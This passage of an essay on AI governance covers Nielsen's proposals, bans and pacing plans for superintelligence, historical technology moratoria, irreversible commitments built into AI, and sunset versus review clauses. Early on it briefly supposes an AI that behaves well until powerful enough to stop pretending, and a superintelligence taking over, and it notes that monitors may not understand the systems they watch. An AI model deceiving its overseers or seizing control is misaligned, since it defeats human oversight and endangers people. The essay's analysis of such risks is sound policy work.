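Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, objects that if a single superintelligence will end up in charge, giving it the right goals matters more than anything else, because no amount of spread-out capacity would help once it had taken over. Nielsen replies that companies will pay for that work anyway, so an extra person can do more good elsewhere.

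His own account of markets makes this reply less reassuring. He argues that companies are good at preventing harm that customers notice quickly, such as aircraft crashes, and bad at preventing harm that is hidden, delayed or suffered by other people. An AI that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop pretending would pose a hidden harm of this kind. Companies may therefore pay for AI that is polite and useful while neglecting the research that would reveal its real goals.

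### Could people watch for danger without a central watcher?

One of Nielsen's proposals for dealing with hidden harm is an AI danger tax, which would charge developers for the damage their systems might do to others. For a system that could wipe out humanity, the right tax would be practically unlimited, so it would amount to a ban. Setting the rate for anything less dangerous would be very difficult. The US government valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden, and scientists understand carbon dioxide far better than the dangers of future AI.

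His other main proposal is "provably beneficial surveillance", monitoring whose technical design would limit what the watchers can learn and do, so that nobody has to trust them. His test case is DNA synthesis. Companies that make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA belong to a consortium whose members check orders against a list of dangerous germs. Researchers have proposed checking encrypted orders, so the screening service never sees what a customer is making. Companies would also keep encrypted records. If a new germ caused an outbreak, an independent authority could use a digital key, much like a search warrant, to find out whether anyone had ordered its DNA.

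This is much narrower than Bostrom's freedom tags, since it monitors one kind of purchase rather than everyone's life. It could help against people who order the parts of a known germ, but it would do little against a germ unlike any on the list, which a superintelligence might design. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general watching the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The general would see people processing vast amounts of uranium and have no idea why. Inspectors who understood much less than the system they were monitoring would be in the same position.

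In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen says that surveillance can't be made both safe and effective with current knowledge, though he sees promising ideas. He adds that nobody is close to a convincing overall programme. His position has otherwise changed little, and in *New Essay* he describes the 2026 text as a condensed version of his longer ones. He still calls himself an optimist, and he hopes people will develop imaginative proposals now so that governments can use them if an AI disaster makes drastic action politically possible.

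His 2025 essay also counts a pause or slowdown as a useful kind of safety work. He needs some such measure because distributed defences can't stop a weapon that nothing can defend against. Somebody would have to prevent people from building it, and be able to lift the restriction if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

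## How would proposals to ban, pause or pace AI be reversed if they proved wrong?

A restriction on AI could rest on a mistake. If superintelligence turned out to be easy to control, people would be giving up cures and wealth for nothing. Whether they could lift the restriction would depend partly on its terms.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strictest proposal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They would ban work on it worldwide, ban research into more efficient AI, and forbid anyone from owning more than eight of the best 2024 chips outside monitored sites. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has drafted a treaty along similar lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,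 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025. Its single sentence, given in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes a longer case in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes in the chapter *Engineering the future* to close the "gates" to superintelligence while developing weaker AI as a tool.

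People inside the AI companies have asked for less. On 28 July 2026, employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", on which the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable so that safety work can keep up.

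| Proposal | What it restricts | Who enforces it | What ends it | If its premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Work towards superintelligence, and large unmonitored groups of chips | An international coalition, by force if necessary | No end date | Governments would have to agree to repeal it |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | The United States, China and a technical body | Agreement of every member of its Executive Council | Either the United States or China could keep it going |
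| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support, at the earliest | Public opposition could keep it going |
| *Keep the Future Human* | AI that is autonomous, general and superhuman all at once | Governments, partly through limits on computing power | A guarantee of safety | Cures come later, and perhaps nobody can give the guarantee |
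| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Governments, if they ever use the tools | Nothing to end | The tools go unused |
| Amodei's September essay | The speed at which AI becomes more capable | Companies at first, then governments | Safety work catching up, with no date | Progress comes somewhat later |

### How the draft treaty could end

Scher and colleagues would ban training any AI model using more than 10^24 computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a leading type of AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored building. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

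The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving AI alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. But the treaty's article on duration doesn't mention these conditions. It sets no end date and leaves any change to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

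The council could amend the treaty only by consensus. Scher and colleagues chose this rule to stop governments weakening the treaty under short-term pressure. If the ban proved unnecessary and each member independently had an 80% chance of recognising this and voting to lift it, a council of two would have a 64% chance of lifting the ban, and a council of five a 33% chance. The council would have to hold a review conference every three years, but it could ignore the other countries' recommendations.

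A country could also withdraw with 12 months' notice, but this would not free it to build superintelligence. It would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making them. If it later started work on superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The attackers would have to say publicly what would make them stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Any deaths from such an attack would be irreversible, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary and governments lifted the ban.

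It might also be hard to find out that the ban was unnecessary. The treaty's technical body could test models trained within the limits and might find that an alignment method works well on these weak systems. But the dispute is about systems far beyond the limits. Someone who thought superintelligence would be safe couldn't prove it by building it, and if they were wrong, the attempt could kill everyone.

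Scher and colleagues would ban some research because a limit on computing alone would gradually stop working. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as a run 243 (3^5) times larger does today, so the limit would no longer prevent the systems it was meant to prevent.

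The treaty is easier to reverse in one respect, because it lets owners keep their chips. Scher and colleagues also considered another option, dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene, but the world would face the same delay if it decided to lift the ban. Keeping the chips makes it quicker both to resume development legitimately and to cheat.

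Governments might also abandon the treaty because they no longer trusted each other, even if nobody had learned how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could fear a secret project in another country and feel they had to either let it succeed or build superintelligence themselves.

### Consensus, consent and proof

The Statement on Superintelligence sets clearer conditions than the treaty for lifting its prohibition, but it gives nobody the job of deciding when scientists agree or when the public has accepted the risk. It also forbids lifting the prohibition before both conditions hold, but doesn't require anyone to lift it afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, denies that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if somebody can show that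 the measures are adequate, but until then the statement has the same effect as a ban.

One of the two conditions could also be met without the other. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This suggests that many people would accept a scientific consensus. But a campaign group commissioned the poll, and we can't tell from the answers how people would react to a real announcement that superintelligence was ready. They might distrust the experts, or object for reasons other than safety, such as losing their jobs.

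Aguirre sets a standard that depends less on opinion. In Keep The Future Human, he says a guarantee should give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. He hopes that mathematicians and AI tools will eventually prove that an AI system has certain properties, such as allowing people to switch it off. Such proofs are currently possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties. If superintelligence were safe but too complicated for anyone to prove it, his proposal would still prohibit it.

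He accepts that waiting would delay cures and calls this "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. That is true of humanity as a whole but not of the people who would die during the wait, which is why the models produced such different best launch dates for the two.

### Pacing, and what has happened since

The July letter doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories think the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow AI down deliberately, according to Fortune (2026). If their fears proved wrong, governments would have paid for tools they didn't need, but would have no restriction to lift. The main danger is that governments might use the tools for something else, such as protecting favoured companies.

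*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes Amodei's three-step plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says he isn't asking anyone to halt training, and thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

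If he is wrong about the danger, a delay of a year or two would do little harm compared with a ban lasting decades. His plan is therefore easier to reverse than that of MIRI's team, but if the problem is harder than he thinks, the delay could end before anyone has solved it. MIRI's team thinks even a five-year pause might be too short.

State lawmakers who sponsored three AI safety laws had made a similar request eight days before his essay appeared. In a letter of 4 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they asked the companies to agree on a framework for pacing and to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems. Applying that test would require comparing the two, and there is no agreed measure of progress in alignment.

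So far the companies have mostly adopted the parts they can carry out alone. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed to outside evaluators and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps his company had taken towards them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards his five main principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override stricter rules elsewhere.

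A company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, so the commitment is unlikely to become permanent by accident. Making it last is harder than reversing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing belief among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

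The US government also lifted one recent restriction quickly. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of US export controls, according to Fortune, and then access resumed. But these were finished products with customers waiting for them. If a ban covered a system that didn't exist yet, no customers would be pressing to get it back, though many investors might push to lift the ban.

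### Do moratoria become permanent?

Earlier restrictions on technology have had very different endings.

| Restriction | When it began | Original terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Wait until scientists have assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them | Scientists replaced it with safety rules after a conference in February 1975 |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Wait until the government adopts a new policy | The government resumed funding in December 2017, with a special review of risky projects |
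| EU approval of new genetically modified products | October 1998, in practice | Wait for rules on labelling and tracing, according to five countries in 1999 | Approvals for import resumed in May 2004, but farmers still grow almost no modified crops |
| Swedish nuclear power | 1980, after Three Mile Island | Close every reactor by 2010 | Parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacement reactors |
| Italian nuclear power | 1987, after Chernobyl | No end date | The last plants closed in 1990, and voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011 |
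| German nuclear power | 2011, after Fukushima | Close every reactor by the end of 2022 | The last three closed in April 2023 |
| Japanese nuclear power | 2011, after Fukushima | Pass new safety checks before restarting | Reactors began to restart in 2015 |

The 1974 pause is the most encouraging example. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that the resulting bacteria might spread disease. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most, and proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next. At that meeting, in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Scher and colleagues point out that the resulting guidelines still prohibited some work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. As more experiments passed without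 harm, the US government relaxed its rules.

Gain-of-function research can make a virus more infectious or deadly, in order to learn how it might evolve. The US pause covered research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and lasted more than three years, until the government had a new policy. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until another policy was ready. Lifting a restriction therefore doesn't settle the argument over it, and a government can later restore it.

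National governments in Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops without passing a law against them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then approvals for import had resumed, but growing the crops remained controversial. Companies first applied in 2001 to grow a maize known as 1507, and they were still waiting in 2014, when 19 of the 28 member states opposed it. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation without showing that a crop was dangerous, and more than half did so.

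The restrictions that ended quickly had somebody responsible for writing their replacement rules. Berg's group called a meeting, and the US government ordered a review. California instead made the end of its ban on new nuclear plants depend on a decision it doesn't control. Since 1976 it has forbidden them until the federal government approves a proven way to dispose permanently of their most radioactive waste. The federal government has never opened a permanent store for waste from power plants, and California's ban was still in force in 2025.

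It also mattered who suffered from the delay. Biologists wanted to get back to their experiments, and grain exporters could take their complaint to an international body. European shoppers had little reason to demand modified maize, since ordinary maize cost about the same. Japan had to import a lot of fuel to replace the power from its reactors, which gave its government a strong reason to restart them.

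Restrictions were easier to reverse when people kept the equipment and skills. A laboratory can resume an experiment within weeks. Sweden still had ten of its twelve reactors in 2010, so its parliament could reverse its policy before the reactors were gone. Italy had closed all its plants and would have had to start again. A new accident can also renew an old ban. Italy's government was planning to return to nuclear power, but the Fukushima disaster happened three months before the 2011 referendum, and more than 90% of voters rejected the plan.

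These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they don't show what share of moratoria become permanent. They suggest that evidence of safety is often not enough to lift one. AI companies would resemble the biologists in being eager to continue, and they have far more money at stake, so people would be unlikely to forget about a pause. But a global treaty backed by military force would be very different from a voluntary pause among scientists. If the treaty closed the main AI companies for decades, many of the people with a reason to ask for its repeal would be gone.

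### Promises built into machines

All of these restrictions depended on people who could change their minds. AI might make it possible to create a commitment that nobody could reverse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this possibility.

They worry that if other countries believed the United States was about to gain overwhelming power from AI, those countries might attack first to prevent it. The United States could try to reassure them by promising never to use AI to threaten their survival. But a country that had become far stronger than all the others could break its promise without suffering much for it. The promise might also fail because new leaders took over or because power changed the existing ones.

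One answer would be to make the promise technically impossible to break. For example, developers could build AI systems that always refused to help conquer another country. But those systems would probably help design later ones, which might not refuse. Each system would therefore also have to refuse to help build a successor unless it had the same restrictions.

Nobody knows how to reliably pass a guarantee of reversibility from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing it on correctly, the guarantee would have only about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. For a 90% chance of surviving that long, each generation would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

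Patell and Guest warn that permanently building respect for other countries' borders into AI would also be dangerous if it worked. Developers need to be able to correct mistakes in an AI's goals, and this technique would deliberately prevent that. Anyone who could use it could also build in "poorly chosen or malicious principles". Though meant to prevent war, it could therefore bring about the kind of lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described.

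This also affects bans on superintelligence. Suppose governments built AI monitors to find and stop forbidden research, and made sure that nobody could alter them. The ban would withstand cheats and ambitious politicians, but also people who had learned that it was unnecessary. Other countries can fully trust a government's promise only if that government can't take it back, even to correct a mistake.

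Patell and Guest consider a less drastic method, in which the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. They point out that returning the assets on a fixed date could defeat the purpose. Suppose a government would gain 100 by breaking its promise but has put up assets worth 120 for ten years. It would lose 20 overall if it broke the promise during those years, but would gain the full 100 if it waited until the assets were returned.

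They suggest using AI chips held in another country that the United States could keep running remotely. The arrangement could continue indefinitely, because Americans could still use the chips. Alternatively, the third party could return the assets some years after AI reached an agreed level of ability, which would give other countries time to catch up or negotiate before the promise expired. Both methods could fail if AI made a country so rich that losing the assets hardly mattered, or so powerful that it could take them back. But unlike an unchangeable machine, both leave the decision with people, who can still correct a mistake if they are willing to lose the assets.

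### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause makes people reconsider the law but leaves it in force if they can't agree. MIRI's draft treaty has reviews every three years and no sunset clause.

The choice between them matters most when governments are deadlocked. With a sunset clause, deadlock ends the ban, perhaps while it is still needed. With a review clause, deadlock continues the ban, perhaps after it has stopped being useful. If the ban has a probability *q* of still being needed, ending it too early would cost *L*, and keeping it unnecessarily would cost *D*, then a sunset clause is better when

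(1 − *q*) × *D* > *q* × *L*, or *q* < *D*/(*D* + *L*).

Suppose ending a necessary ban brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm, *L*, is 20. If an unnecessary ban would last only another three years and do 2 units of harm, a sunset clause is better only if the chance that the ban is still needed is below about 9%. If an unnecessary ban would last forever and do 50 units of harm, a sunset clause is better if that chance is below about 71%. Relying on reviews is therefore much safer if governments will lift an unnecessary ban at a later review, and the case for a sunset clause is much stronger if they probably won't.

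The objection to sunset clauses is that an easily lifted ban may not hold even until its expiry date. AI companies could keep their chips and staff ready, and investors could pay them to wait. Game theory gives another reason. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each kept its agreement to be careful because it would have lost future gains by breaking it. If both know that the agreement ends after ten years, neither has future gains to lose by cheating in the tenth. Since each expects the other to cheat then, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

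Real people often cooperate for longer than this theory predicts, but they tend to cheat as the end approaches. If a ban instead ended when certain conditions were met, nobody would know the end date in advance. But if the conditions were as hard to satisfy as California's, the ban might never end.

A treaty's official duration is also a poor guide to how long it will last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely because they still wanted it. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

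Governments could also lift a ban gradually. MIRI's treaty already lets its technical body change the limits on training unless a council member vetoes the change. The body might raise the limit tenfold at each three-year review if the most capable models allowed so far had passed their tests. After nine years the limit would be 10^27 operations, a thousand times the original. People who thought the danger was exaggerated could gather evidence, and governments could stop raising the limit if the tests went badly. But this works only if trouble appears in a system weak enough to control, and Scher and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop dangerous abilities.
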